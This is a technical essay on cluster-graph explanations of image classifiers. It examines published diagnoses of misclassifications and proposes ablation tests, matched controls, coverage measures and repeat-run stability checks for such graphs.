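A class graph for "pineapple" shows what pineapple photographs have in common, but it doesn't explain why VGG-16 classified one of them as a swing. To explain a single prediction, Konforti and colleagues build a new graph from the photograph's cluster assignments. Kowal and colleagues instead take the class graphs for the predicted and true classes and check which one contains the concept nearest to each region of the photograph.

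### A pineapple called a swing

Konforti and colleagues build the image graph by running their node-selection algorithm on this one photograph, starting from the predicted class, "swing". Beside each node they print the photograph, with red dots on the positions that belong to that node's word, and the share of positions the word fills. A reader can check whether the dots for "Sand-texture" lie on sand.

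The top layer has words for a vertical rope shape, sand and foliage. The rope shape traces back to vertical stripes in the third layer and an isolated vertical line in the second. Foliage comes mainly from "Vegetation" in the third layer, which depends on second-layer words for brown and green vertical structures and for ground. The bottom layer has green and bright vertical edges.

Konforti and colleagues observed that these words occur in the photograph and are typical of images that the network classifies as swings, and inferred that the words led to the error. This is doubtful for foliage, because the class graph for "pineapple" also contains vegetation. The score compares a word's frequency in swing images with its frequency overall, so foliage could score high even if it were just as common in pineapple images.

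| | Foliage | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the photograph | 60 | 12 |
| Overall rate | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Rate in images classified as swings | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Rate in images classified as pineapples | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Score for "swing" | 41.6 | 16.6 |
| Score for "swing" over "pineapple" | −13.4 | 25.0 |

Foliage would rank first in the image graph even though it favours "pineapple" over "swing". The last row replaces the overall rate in the score with the rate for the true class. This needs no further training because the dictionary already covers both classes, and it would be a better starting point for explaining why the network confused one class with another.

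ResNet50 classified the same photograph correctly. Konforti and colleagues show part of its graph, where a word in block 13 leads to a word in block 16 and then to "pineapple". Both words lie on the fruit and have strong pineapple features. VGG-16's graph includes only words that support "swing", so it could omit a pineapple word that was present in the photograph. The graph therefore doesn't establish that VGG-16 overlooked the fruit. ResNet50's top words also lie much closer to the output than VGG-16's, and words from such a late stage would probably look more like whole objects in any network.

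### A tricycle called a rickshaw and a church called a vault

Kowal and colleagues divide the misclassified photograph into regions, as they would to build a graph, then compare each region's average activity with the concept centres in the two class graphs. They outline regions in red if they are closer to the predicted class and in green if they are closer to the true class.

In a photograph of a tricycle that ResNet50 classified as a rickshaw, most regions were red. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, while the background and a collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts in layers 2 to 4. The photograph lacked other things typical of tricycle pictures, such as children.

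In the main text, Kowal and colleagues write only that the rickshaw matches "may cause the error". Their caption says more firmly that the model focuses heavily on the hood from layer 2 onwards. The evidence doesn't support the caption's claim, because the distance measures how closely the hood's activity resembles that of rickshaw parts, not how much the hood affected the class score. A hood that looks like a rickshaw's should match rickshaw concepts even in a network that classifies the photograph correctly.

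The first check should be to run the same matching on tricycles that ResNet50 classifies correctly. If most of their regions are also red, the red regions in the misclassified photograph do not explain the error. The number of concepts could also bias the result. If the rickshaw graph had 12 concepts in a layer and the tricycle graph had 8, a region that resembled none of them would match a rickshaw concept about 60 per cent of the time.

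The second example is a photograph of a church that ResNet50 misclassified as a vault. The door matched a church concept, but several regions outside it matched vault concepts in layers 2 to 4. In the text, Kowal and colleagues suspect that these outer regions caused the error, and in the caption they suspect the cement door frame. They add that the photograph lacks sky and cylindrical columns, which are typical of the church class. A researcher could test these explanations separately by replacing the door frame in one copy of the photograph and adding sky to another.

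### A car that joins the trucks

In a fully connected network, each image belongs to one cluster per layer, which makes it easier to locate an error. Konforti and colleagues followed a misclassified image of a car along its most probable path through such a network, trained on CIFAR-10. In the third layer, the image was in a cluster whose members go on to either car or truck clusters. It went on to a truck cluster and remained in truck clusters until the final classification.

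They call such a cluster a "decision junction" and draw it as a two-dimensional scatter plot. They label each activation vector by the cluster it joins next, then use linear discriminant analysis to find the projection that best separates the labelled groups. This can exaggerate the separation, because even randomly chosen groups could look distinct when there are so many dimensions and so few images. Each layer has 1,000 neurons, and CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would give only 1,500 per cluster on average.

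They observed the path, at least under their model, but their explanation, that the car's unusual rear looks like the front of a truck, is a guess from looking at the picture. The car's colour or position could also be responsible, since a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel and may respond differently when the car moves slightly. Recolouring the car, shifting it a few pixels and trying other cars seen from behind would narrow down the cause. Reporting the probabilities along the path would also help, because the path alone does not show when a truck cluster was chosen over a car cluster by only 0.51 to 0.49.

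### How to test the rickshaw diagnosis

None of these four accounts reports changing the suspected feature and running the network again. For the tricycle, this would take little work:

1. Record the margin, which is the logit for "rickshaw" minus the logit for "tricycle".
2. Replace the hood with a plausible continuation of the background, and run the network again. Don't use a black patch, since the network may respond to its outline, and don't add a child, since missing children are another suspected cause.
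3. Restore the hood and replace other patches of the same size and shape, one at a time. Choose patches that did not match rickshaw concepts.
4. Restore everything and replace the background, which is the rival suspect.
5. Paste the hood into tricycle photographs that the network classifies correctly. As a control, paste in an unrelated object of similar size and colour.

Suppose removing the hood lowers the margin from 1.5 to −0.8, a drop of 2.3. If the control patches lower it by 0.3 on average and never by more than 0.9, the hood contributed to the error. If the control patches lower it by about 2, almost any damage to the photograph would have changed the prediction. If removing the hood instead lowers the margin by only 0.2, while replacing the background lowers it by 2.5, the hood contributed little to the error.

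Editing the photograph can't show whether the error began in layer 2. For that, a researcher would have to suppress the hood concept inside the network. Kowal and colleagues have a formula for suppressing concepts, which they use in a general test of their method:

z′ = z − ε q / ‖q‖,

where z is the layer's activity, q is the concept's centre and ε sets the strength. Here it should apply only to the hood's positions in layer 2. The researcher would then measure the margin and repeat the matching in layers 3 and 4. If the hood still matched rickshaw concepts there, the layer-2 concept would not be a sufficient explanation for the later matches.

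The control should subtract another concept's centre with the same ε at the same positions. A random direction is too weak a control because the centres in one layer can be similar. For example, (5, 4, 1) and (5, 1, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.79, so subtracting one removes much of the other. If suppressing "wheel" at the hood's positions changes the margin as much as suppressing "hood", the effect isn't specific to the hood.

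### Errors that researchers tested by intervening

Researchers have run such tests with related methods. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) collects one activation vector from each of a million images, arranges the vectors on a flat map and averages those in each cell. The cells resemble clusters, but no edges link them across layers. In the atlas for "great white shark", Carter (2019) noticed something like a baseball and suspected that the network confused its red stitching with a shark's open mouth. Adding a patch of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the prediction to "great white shark". OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes a similar test with noodles, which the network associates with woks rather than frying pans. Adding noodles to the corner of an image was enough to make the network misclassify it.

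Unlike the four error cases, these edits show that a suspected feature can change a prediction. They don't show which property of the feature matters. Pasting in a plain white ball would have helped test whether the stitching was responsible.

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) investigated images that ResNet50 wrongly classified as bees. Other researchers had linked this error to flower petals because captions of the images often mentioned them. Cao and colleagues group neurons by the image patches that activate them, and in a late layer they found groups for pink petals, green background and bees. Most of the misclassified images strongly activated the petal and background groups. Switching off the neurons in those two groups changed the predictions from "bee" to other classes, while switching off random neurons had a negligible effect.

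Random neurons are a weak control here because the method selects the neurons in its groups for their influence on "bee", so switching off any of them could lower the bee score, whatever they represent. More convincingly, Cao and colleagues found that the images whose bee score fell most when they switched off each group contained the matching feature. This makes petals and green backgrounds likely causes of the error, and it is the best-tested diagnosis among these examples.

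*Show and Tell* (2025) goes further and corrects an error, but in a network built for such corrections. The network is a concept bottleneck model, which scores named concepts and computes the class from those scores. It misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter after detecting mostly sign-related concepts in the region of the lights. The researchers increased the activations in that region of the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color", and the prediction became correct. Both concepts count towards "traffic light", so strengthening them could correct the prediction whatever had caused the error. To test whether the sign-related concepts caused it, the researchers would need to weaken only those concepts.

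### When no cluster fits

Nearest-centre matching always finds a match, however poor. If the hood lies 7.0 from a rickshaw centre and 7.4 from a tricycle centre, it gets a red outline, even if members of both clusters normally lie within 2 of their centres. In that case, the method should report that the hood resembles neither cluster.

The nearest centre can also be the wrong one if the clusters differ in spread. Suppose a region is 4 units from the centre of a tight cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 units from the centre of a loose cluster with a standard deviation of 3. It lies four standard deviations from the first centre but only 1.7 from the second, so it would be a fairly ordinary member of the second cluster.

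*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) calculates how much relevance each concept received in each prediction, then fits a Gaussian mixture to these values for each class. The mixture accounts for the spread of the values and is used to measure how likely a new prediction is to belong to each component. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies the approach to models that outline or locate objects in images. It compares each new prediction with the nearest typical pattern and labels the prediction ordinary or an outlier. Its tests delete and insert concepts to measure how well the explanations match the model, but they don't measure whether the labels help anyone catch errors.

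The same idea would be easy to add to both graph methods. A Connectome could omit the outline of any region that is further from its nearest cluster centre than 95 per cent of that cluster's members. Inference graphs already have a density, p(x), so Konforti and colleagues could mark the positions in the photograph where it is very low.

### What typical paths leave out

Because an image graph relies on typical links, it can omit an unusual feature that fits a cluster well. A spiky texture on the pineapple would score zero if its word were as common in swing images as elsewhere, even if the texture strongly pushed the network toward predicting "swing". The Connectome can also miss features that are rare in a class.

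The Interlayer Concept Graph in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* depends less on what is typical. Its concepts come from many images, but for each photograph it keeps those that contribute most to that photograph's class score. It also computes the edges separately for each photograph with integrated gradients, which raises the earlier layer's activity from zero to its actual value and averages the gradients along the way. For the unit discussed earlier, which computes max(0, wheel + asphalt − 5), with both activities at 4, the gradient is 1 over the last 37.5 per cent of the increase and 0 before that. Each feature therefore contributes 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, and the two contributions add up to the unit's output of 3.

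In one example, ResNet50 called a tiger cat a boxer dog. The graph has one route from the lower half of the photograph through striped, cat-like concepts to "tiger cat", and another from the upper half to "boxer". In a second example, the researchers altered the pixels of a border collie photograph so that the network would call it a sea slug. The graph links the error to a black-and-white stripe concept from the dog's fur and a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept. With the unaltered photograph as a control, subtracting its edge weights from those of the altered version would show which links the pixel changes affected.

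The researchers judged both examples by eye and don't claim to have formally identified causes. They also tested the edges on 100 other images by removing earlier concepts in order of estimated importance. The later layer's resemblance to the target concept fell fastest when they used integrated gradients to estimate importance, so the edges carry useful information on average. This does not confirm either diagnosis. Cropping out the upper half of the cat photograph would be a simple next step.

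This method can still lose unusual features, because it rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few cluster centres and drops the remainder. In ResNet50, the remainder was 37 to 69 per cent as long as the original vector, depending on the layer. Common features shape the centres, so rare ones are especially likely to end up in the remainder. A useful test would be to run the rest of the network on the rewritten vectors. If it no longer predicts "boxer", the graph leaves out something essential to the error.

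### From chosen examples to measured benefit

Authors tend to publish the misclassifications that make a good story. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the examples in its comparison of fireboats and streetcars as cherry-picked. Neither Konforti and colleagues nor Kowal and colleagues report how many misclassified photographs they examined, or how often the graph suggested no cause. Given a dozen nodes with several example images each, a reader could probably find a plausible explanation for almost any error. Drawing 20 errors at random and publishing every graph, including the confusing ones, would show much better how often the methods help.

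None of these error analyses measures whether people find the causes of errors more often or faster with a graph than with a heatmap. A fair trial would need errors with known causes. Researchers could train a classifier on photographs in which most rickshaws have a hood and few tricycles do, then confirm by editing images that the network relies on the hood. They could give half the participants graphs of the network's errors and the other half heatmaps, then count how many in each group named the hood.

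## Testing whether the graph describes the network

Anyone who reads a cluster graph as a description of a network assumes that the clusters contain information about the class, that the network uses that information, and that the edges match how it does so. Each assumption needs its own evidence. A sky cluster could help someone guess that a photograph shows an airliner even if the network doesn't use the sky, and a network could use both wheels and asphalt without combining them.

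### Class information in visual words

Konforti and colleagues supported the first claim by training linear classifiers on word histograms from six layers of ResNet20. A classifier using about 50 words from the last layer nearly matched the network's error of 8.8 per cent.

The result for the last layer is less surprising than it looks. ResNet20 averages its last block's output over the grid, then applies one linear layer. If every activation vector lay exactly at the centre of its word, the network's own score for a class would be

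score = Σ_k h_k (w · μ_k) + b,

where h_k is the share of positions that belong to word k, μ_k is the word's centre, and w and b are the weights and bias for the class. This is already a linear classifier on the histogram. As long as the words blur the vectors only slightly, training should find one that does about as well as the network.

But training can also find different weights. If sky fills 60 per cent of the positions in aeroplane photographs and 20 per cent in other photographs, the classifier will probably count sky towards "aeroplane", even if w · μ_sky is zero and sky adds nothing to the network's score. The histograms therefore show what information is available, but not whether the network uses it.

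The discriminative loss makes the test even easier to pass, because it trains the words to reduce the same error that the test measures. Training the words without labels would make the test fairer.

A better experiment would replace every activation vector with the centre of its word and run the rest of the network, instead of using the trained classifier. If the error stayed near 8.8 per cent, the words would preserve the information that the later layers use. This would also test the earlier layers more fairly, because a histogram discards the spatial arrangement that later filters use. A good result would still apply to the whole dictionary, not to the few words in a published graph.

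### Suppressing a concept

Kowal and colleagues tested whether networks use the concepts in a Connectome by weakening some of the concepts and measuring the loss of accuracy. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they chose one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the layer's activity, with increasing strength. For comparison, they subtracted random directions. In every network, accuracy on the class fell faster when they subtracted concept directions. For MobileNetv3, they report an area under the accuracy curve of 0.24 with concept directions and 0.32 with random ones.

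So networks are more sensitive to the concept directions than to random ones. But a random direction is as weak a control here as it would be for the tricycle's hood, because the centres in a layer share much of that layer's average activity. For example, if a layer has centres at (6, 5, 5) for wheels, (5, 6, 5) for asphalt and (5, 5, 6) for sky, the cosine similarity of wheels and sky is 85/86, or 0.99. In a layer with 512 channels, a random direction with as many negative as positive entries is nearly orthogonal to the average activity, and its similarity with any centre is typically only about 0.04, positive or negative.

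Removing the layer's average from each centre first would help. In the example, the centre for wheels becomes (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) and the centre for sky becomes (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67). Their similarity is then −0.5, so subtracting one would no longer have much the same effect as subtracting the other.

The last layer has a separate problem. The network classifies most tow trucks correctly, so the average activity of almost any group of tow-truck regions in that layer points towards a high score for "tow truck". Subtracting that average will lower the score even if the regions were grouped at random. Because the experiment suppressed concepts in four layers at once, the last layer could account for most of the difference between the curves. Testing one layer at a time, with randomly grouped regions as the control, would show whether the clustering contributed anything.

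It would also help to measure accuracy on other classes. If suppressing a wheel concept lowers accuracy on jays as much as on tow trucks, the suppression has damaged the network in general.

### Path strength and class scores

To test the edges, Kowal and colleagues compared each concept's average path strength with its logit sum. Average path strength is the mean edge weight on the concept's paths to the class. To get the logit sum, they ran the concept's cut-out regions through the network and added up the logits for the class. The two measures were positively correlated in VGG16, ViT-b and the other networks they tested, and they took this as a sign that the edge weights are meaningful.

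Several other things could produce this correlation. When logits are positive, their sum grows with the number of regions, so a concept with 60 regions and an average logit of 3 gets 180, while one with 20 regions and an average logit of 6 gets only 120. With negative logits, more regions make the sum lower. Using the mean logit per region would avoid this.

Path strength and logits could also rise together because both tend to increase with depth. Using the average edge weights for the standard ResNet50, a typical concept has a path strength of about 0.59 in the first selected layer, 0.65 in the second, 0.70 in the third and 0.92 in the last. The regions also grow with depth, and a region showing half a tow truck will usually get a higher logit than one showing a small patch of paint. If the plots combine concepts from several layers, path strength and logits could therefore be correlated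 even if every edge between hidden layers were wrong.

The TCAV link at the end of every path might also produce the correlation by itself. A simple check would be to shuffle the edge weights between each pair of hidden layers and recalculate the path strengths. If the correlation within each layer remains after shuffling, it provides no evidence about those edges.

Averaging edge weights can also hide a reversed link. A weight of 0.5 means no effect, so a weight of 0.0 means the link is reversed. Yet a path with weights of 0.9, 0.0 and 0.9 has a strength of 0.6, the same as a path with three weights of 0.6.

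A rough alternative is to rescale each weight e to 2e − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no effect, and multiply the rescaled weights.

| Edges on the path | Average | Product after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.0, 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.64 |

The product reveals both the broken link and the reversed one, although it still ignores the size of the effects.

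### Removing a node or a single edge

None of these experiments tests an edge directly, which would mean changing one node's activity and checking whether the later clusters respond as the graph predicts.

Suppose a graph has a strong edge from "wheel" to "wheel on the road" and none from "wheel" to "tree". To test this, a researcher replaces the wheel activity with the layer's average and counts how many positions still belong to each later cluster. The graph is accurate here if "wheel on the road" loses 70 per cent of its positions and "tree" loses 3 per cent, but not if both lose 40 per cent. Over all pairs of clusters, the edge weights should rank the pairs in roughly the same order as the measured losses.

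Removing a node affects everything downstream of it, so testing a single edge requires a narrower change. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines ablating an edge as replacing one input of one component with a fixed value. In language models, *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) replaces that input with zero or an average, runs the model again, and drops the edge if the output hardly changes. The average is the better choice for cluster graphs because it removes the activity specific to wheels, for example, but keeps the activity they share with everything else.

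Clusters have no wires between them that a researcher could cut. But the same effect is possible in five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and save the activity at both layers.
2. In the earlier layer, replace the activity at the "wheel" positions with the layer's average.
3. Compute the later layer from this altered activity.
4. Restore the saved activity at every position of the later layer that does not belong to "wheel on the road".
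5. Run the rest of the network and record the class score.

If the score is normally 10 but falls to 6 when wheels are missing everywhere and to 7 in this test, then about three of the four points that wheels contribute pass through "wheel on the road". An edge weight that ranks this link below links worth half a point would be wrong.

### A network with known parts

For most networks, nobody knows the correct graph in advance. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, addressed this problem by training a network on images with known parts. Each image in their CatFish dataset shows photographs from two ImageNet classes on a plain background, and its label is the pair, such as "tabby-pajama" or "sportscar-loafer". The dataset has 20 such pairs, drawn from ten classes.

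After fine-tuning InceptionV1 on these images, they looked for the circuit behind each single concept, a small part of the network that carries out a particular task. Their method scores a link between two channels by multiplying the earlier channel's activity by a gradient. It then keeps a fixed number of channels per layer with the strongest links to one another.

They then cut each circuit between its first two layers. They set the circuit's channels in the earlier layer to zero, computed the next layer, and restored every channel in that next layer that was outside the circuit. When they cut the sports-car circuit, the network split its predictions for "sportscar-loafer" images roughly equally among all the classes that contain a loafer. This is much better evidence than a fall in accuracy, because the network made exactly the errors we would expect if it could still recognise the loafer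 but not the car.

In the controls, cutting random channels or channels with large weights had almost no effect. Cutting the most active channels had a considerable effect, though a smaller one than cutting the circuit. Any test that compares a node only with random directions or channels may therefore detect little more than high activity.

CatFish makes the task easier than ordinary photographs would, because its two parts never overlap the way wheels and roads do. The cut also removes all the links between two layers of a circuit at once, so it doesn't test the weight of any one link. For ordinary photographs, Rajaram and colleagues found a circuit for cars in the original InceptionV1 and replaced the activity along each of its paths with activity from a photograph of a banana. This changed the output for sports cars more than doing the same to circuits chosen at random, by weight, or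 by attribution to the car classes.

CatFish would be an excellent test for cluster graphs. A class graph for "tabby-pajama" should contain separate nodes for the cat and the pyjamas, and suppressing the cat node should leave the network unable to distinguish between the pyjama classes. If a method fails this test, there is little reason to trust its graphs for other classes, such as "tow truck".

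### Controls with similar activity

*Granular Concept Circuits* reports that switching off circuits has a large effect in four convolutional networks. The table shows the average logit for 100 random ImageNet images before and after the researchers set neurons to zero. They set the same number of neurons to zero for each column.

| Network | Nothing removed | Circuits removed | Neurons outside circuits removed | Random neurons removed |
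|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

In ResNet50, removing the circuits lowers the logit by 10.8, about seven times as much as removing random neurons. In MobileNetV3, it lowers the logit by 4.4, less than twice as much as removing random neurons. The circuits contain neurons that matter, but each circuit starts from a neuron whose activity on the image is among the top 1 per cent for all images. Setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing, so removing random neurons was bound to have a smaller effect. Equally active neurons from outside the circuits would make a better comparison.

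A second experiment removed or added the edges in the last block of ResNet50, strongest first. Removing the strongest edges lowered performance and adding them raised it. The gradient-based method of Rajaram and colleagues did slightly better in this test than the one in *Granular Concept Circuits*, which switches off one neuron at a time to measure its effect on the next layer. Gradients can therefore indicate reasonably well which edges matter, at least over a short distance.

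The best control for a cluster is a similar cluster from another class's graph. To test "wheel" in the graph for "tow truck", a researcher could take clusters at the same layer from the graphs for "church" and "jay", choose those that are about as active and cover about as much of a tow-truck photograph, and suppress them with the same strength. If suppressing "wheel" lowers the tow-truck logit by 3 and suppressing each of twenty matched clusters lowers it by between 0.2 and 1.1, "wheel" passes the test. A wheel cluster from the graph for "tractor" would be a poor control, since the network may well use the same feature for both vehicles.

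Two studies used circuits to correct errors rather than only to measure damage. CLIP can misidentify an object if the image contains a misleading word. Rajaram and colleagues removed a text-detecting circuit from a CLIP model and raised its accuracy on mislabelled traffic lights from 3 to 87 per cent. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, weakened text-related activity in a CLIP transformer, and the share of large-text attacks that succeeded fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent, and random circuits of the same size did not give this protection. These results show that the circuits carry text information that the models use, but not that every link in them is correct.

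### Rebuilding the graph with random weights

Random circuits in a trained network only test whether a method chose the right parts. To test whether the graph depends on what the network learned, researchers would have to rebuild the whole graph on a network with random weights.

Kowal and colleagues criticise some heatmap methods as "insensitive to model changes", citing *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Adebayo and colleagues. Cluster graphs could have the same problem, but neither Kowal's group nor Konforti's reports testing whether its own graphs change when the model does.

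Inference graphs seem particularly likely to have trouble with a comparison against a random network. Even random filters give different outputs for blue sky and grey road, so clustering their activity will produce some recognisable nodes. The photographs are also the same, so wheels will still appear on roads. If the link from "asphalt" to "wheel on the road" has a log ratio of 1.1 in the trained network and 0.9 in the random one, most of the link's strength reflects the photographs. A random network may also assign almost every image to a single class, so the simplest solution is to leave out the class node and compare only the edges between hidden layers.

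Randomizing the network's weights should change individual ITCAV edges, because gradients depend on the weights, but the graph might look just as convincing. In the standard ResNet50, more than half of the possible edges between hidden layers pass the significance test. If about as many passed with random weights, the test would not distinguish learned links from accidental ones.

Comparing individual edges requires matching the nodes of the two graphs. Since both use the same photographs, a researcher can pair the nodes that cover the most similar areas and then check whether their edges rank in the same order. Randomising the network gradually, from the last layer backwards, would also be useful. A graph of the early layers should stay the same until the randomisation reaches them.

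### How much of the class score the nodes account for

A graph can pass all these tests and still leave out most of what the network does. The three words an inference graph shows per layer may all matter, but the other 1,497 in the top layer may together matter more. Neither Konforti and colleagues nor Kowal and colleagues report how much of the class score their visible nodes account for.

To measure this at one layer, a researcher could keep the activity at the positions of the visible nodes, replace everything else with the layer's average, and run the rest of the network:

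coverage = (f_kept − f_average) / (f_full − f_average).

Coverage is (f_kept − f_average) / (f_full − f_average), where f_full is the normal class score, f_kept is the score with only the visible nodes kept, and f_average is the score with the whole layer replaced. If f_full is 12, f_kept is 6 and f_average is 2, coverage is 4/10, or 40 per cent. A control should keep the same number of positions from other nodes, because any three nodes that fill a third of the grid will preserve some of the score.

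The opposite test, which removes the visible nodes and keeps the rest, can give a very different answer. If a network responds to the larger of two features and both have an activity of 4, keeping only one preserves the whole response, but removing one doesn't reduce it. If the network needs both features, removing one eliminates the response, and keeping only one preserves none of it. Both results are therefore worth reporting.

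Żukowska and colleagues ran the test that keeps only the chosen parts, but they chose edges instead of nodes. They studied two transformers, whose nodes are attention heads and other processing blocks. For each class, they took 128 correctly classified photographs and made a copy of each with the object replaced by plausible background. They then went through the edges one at a time, fed each with activity from the altered copy, and discarded it if the class score barely worsened. In ViT-b, less than 10 per cent of the edges were enough to keep accuracy on the class near perfect. By a simple count, that is fewer than about 200 of roughly 2,000 edges.

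This is the strongest evidence so far that a small graph can reproduce a vision model's decision on a class. However, the researchers calculated accuracy only on photographs of the target class, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every photograph would score 100 per cent on zebras. Such an extreme failure is unlikely, because they also report that the model can tell different classes apart without further training when the circuits for those classes are combined. Running each circuit on photographs of other classes would still be the clearest check.

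The altered copies keep the background, so an edge that carries only background information looks unimportant and drops out. That suits a study of objects, but the jay graph also includes branches and leaves, so testing it would also require copies that keep the bird and replace the background.

High coverage also does not make a graph the only correct one. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different photographs of the same class, the overlap between the two sets of edges was 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical sets. At 0.6, two sets of 200 edges share 150. The researchers suggest that the model has several partly overlapping ways to reach the same answer.

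In one of their comparisons, a faster method that estimates each edge's importance from simple gradients did little better than removing edges at random in ViT-b. A version that averages gradients over a series of steps did better, but it needed about ten times as many edges as one-by-one testing to reach similar accuracy. ITCAV uses gradients differently, and convolutional networks may be easier to approximate, as the experiment on ResNet50's last block suggests. But ITCAV relies on the same kind of estimate over much longer distances, so the Connectome's edges need this check.

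### The cost of testing edges

Cluster graphs are small enough to test one edge at a time, although this is slow in large transformers. The average four-layer Connectome for ResNet50 has about 140 possible edges. Testing each on 50 photographs takes 7,000 runs of the network, and ten matched controls per edge add another 70,000. A modern graphics card can process hundreds of images per second with ResNet50, so all these runs should take less than the 15 minutes needed to build the graph.

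A graph of all 16 blocks with about 20 concepts in each would have some 6,000 edges between neighbouring layers. Testing them all with the same controls would take 3.3 million runs, or a few hours of computing, compared with 36 hours to build the graph.

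## How unstable clusters and human labels mislead

An edge can pass every removal test in one graph and be missing from another graph of the same network. Two analysts using the same photographs, layers and code may get different nodes, because clustering begins from a random start and depends on settings that have no correct value. The analysts must also name the clusters, and they can give a sound cluster the wrong name.

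### How two analysts get different graphs

Suppose two channels of a layer give (4, 3) for an image region showing a wheel on asphalt, (4, 1) for a wheel on grass, (1, 3) for a door on asphalt and (1, 1) for a door on grass. An analyst runs k-means with two clusters, starting from two of these four regions picked at random. Four of the six possible pairs lead to a "wheel" cluster and a "door" cluster. The other two lead to an "on asphalt" cluster and an "on grass" cluster, and the algorithm stops there because every region is already closest to its own centre. Two analysts using the same data and method could therefore get different graphs, one showing car parts and the other showing types of ground.

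The usual remedy is to run k-means from many random starting points and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance to the centres. Here the total is 4 for clusters that follow the parts and 9 for clusters that follow the ground, so the first result is kept. This is less reliable when two totals are close. If asphalt and grass differed by 2.9 in the second channel instead of 2, the totals would be 8.4 and 9.0, and a slightly different set of photographs could reverse their order. The mixture models of Konforti and colleagues also start from randomly chosen vectors, so their visual words can vary between runs.

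Raising the number of clusters can make the graph show fewer concepts, because pruning removes clusters with too few regions. In the first selected layer of ResNet50, the Connectome's cutoff seems to be about 32 regions, so an asphalt cluster with 50 regions stays in the graph. If the analyst raises the number of clusters from 25 to 30 and asphalt splits into groups of 27 and 23, both fall below the cutoff and asphalt disappears.

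Before that, the method uses the silhouette score to choose how many regions to divide each photograph into. If the score is 0.42 for two regions and 0.41 for three, it picks two, although the scores barely differ. The difference in the number of regions grows at each earlier layer. With four layers, and every subsequent split in two, the first layer has 16 regions if the method starts with two and 24 if it starts with three. The segmentation algorithm also has a compactness setting, which balances closeness on the grid against similarity of activity. Kowal and colleagues set it to 0.8 and report no other values.

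Edge weights vary with the random images used to train each concept activation vector (CAV). With 40 wheel regions, 50 random images and 512 channels, the classifier has far more dimensions than examples, so many different boundaries separate the two sets perfectly. The boundary it finds depends on the particular images, and a larger random set would reduce the number of possible boundaries. The significance test already requires 20 extra scores for each edge, so their range could be printed beside the weight without computing any more scores. An edge weight of 0.85 is more trustworthy with a range of 0.80 to 0.90 than with a range of 0.55 to 1.00.

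### The evidence on stability

Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that another way of choosing the number of regions could produce a different Connectome. They conclude that "sensitivity to this choice is not a serious limitation", because in their experience the silhouette method consistently produces meaningful segments. That experience is a reason to use the silhouette method, but it is weak evidence of how much the Connectome depends on that choice. For example, one rule might separate a truck from its surroundings, while another might separate truck, road and sky. Both results would look sensible but lead to different graphs. Kowal and colleagues report no repeated runs or comparison with a second rule, so their claim is untested.

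Park and colleagues varied some of NeuroCartography's settings. The groups changed little whether neurons were compared on 50 photographs or 200, or on numbers in between, and the first stage's results stabilized at about 1,500 rounds of hashing. They chose middle values for the number of codes per round because the example patches then looked coherent. But they don't report how often the same group of neurons reappears.

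*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) shows that the number of concepts a neuron appears to detect depends partly on a clustering threshold. The method clusters the images that activate one neuron by merging the closest groups step by step, until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen distance. In the paper's supplement, one neuron has two concepts if that distance is between about 14 and 17, and one concept if it is above 17. The researchers present the threshold as a way to control how fine-grained the concepts are.

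### A repeat-run check

An analyst can measure stability without knowing the correct graph:

1. Keep the photographs, layers and settings fixed, and build the graph ten times from different random starts.
2. Take one cluster from each of two runs, both at the same layer. Divide the number of grid positions that both clusters cover by the number that at least one covers.
3. Count the two as the same cluster if the result is above 0.5. No cluster can have two such partners in one run, because each partner would have to contain more than half of it.
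4. For every node in the first graph, report how many of the other nine runs contain a match. For every edge, report the range of its weights in the runs where both of its nodes have a match.
5. Change one setting at a time, for example to 20 or 30 clusters, and repeat.

If "wheel" covers 600 positions in one run and 500 in another, and the two share 440, their overlap is 440/660, or 0.67, which counts as a match. If the second run instead splits an asphalt cluster evenly into wet and dry asphalt, each half overlaps the original by exactly 0.5, and neither counts as a match. Such a split changes little for the reader, so it helps to list where an unmatched cluster's positions went. The comparison should also include the clusters that the pruning rule discarded, because a node that disappears when it falls from 33 regions to 31 is a different problem from one that never formed again.

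Large clusters overlap more by chance than small ones. Two unrelated clusters that each cover 50% of all positions have an expected overlap of about 0.33, compared with about 0.02 if each covers 4%. An overlap of 0.4 is therefore only slightly above chance for a background node near the output, but well above chance for a small patch near the input.

To compare runs that used different photographs, the analyst needs a common set of images that neither run used. The analyst assigns regions of these images to the nearest centre in each run, then computes the overlaps as before. Building ten four-layer Connectomes takes about two and a half hours on the graphics card that Kowal and colleagues used, which is worth spending to learn which nodes are reliable.

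Stability alone does not make a cluster meaningful. A single cluster containing every region would reappear in every run, as would one that formed only because its regions have similar outlines on a black background.

### From a cluster to a word

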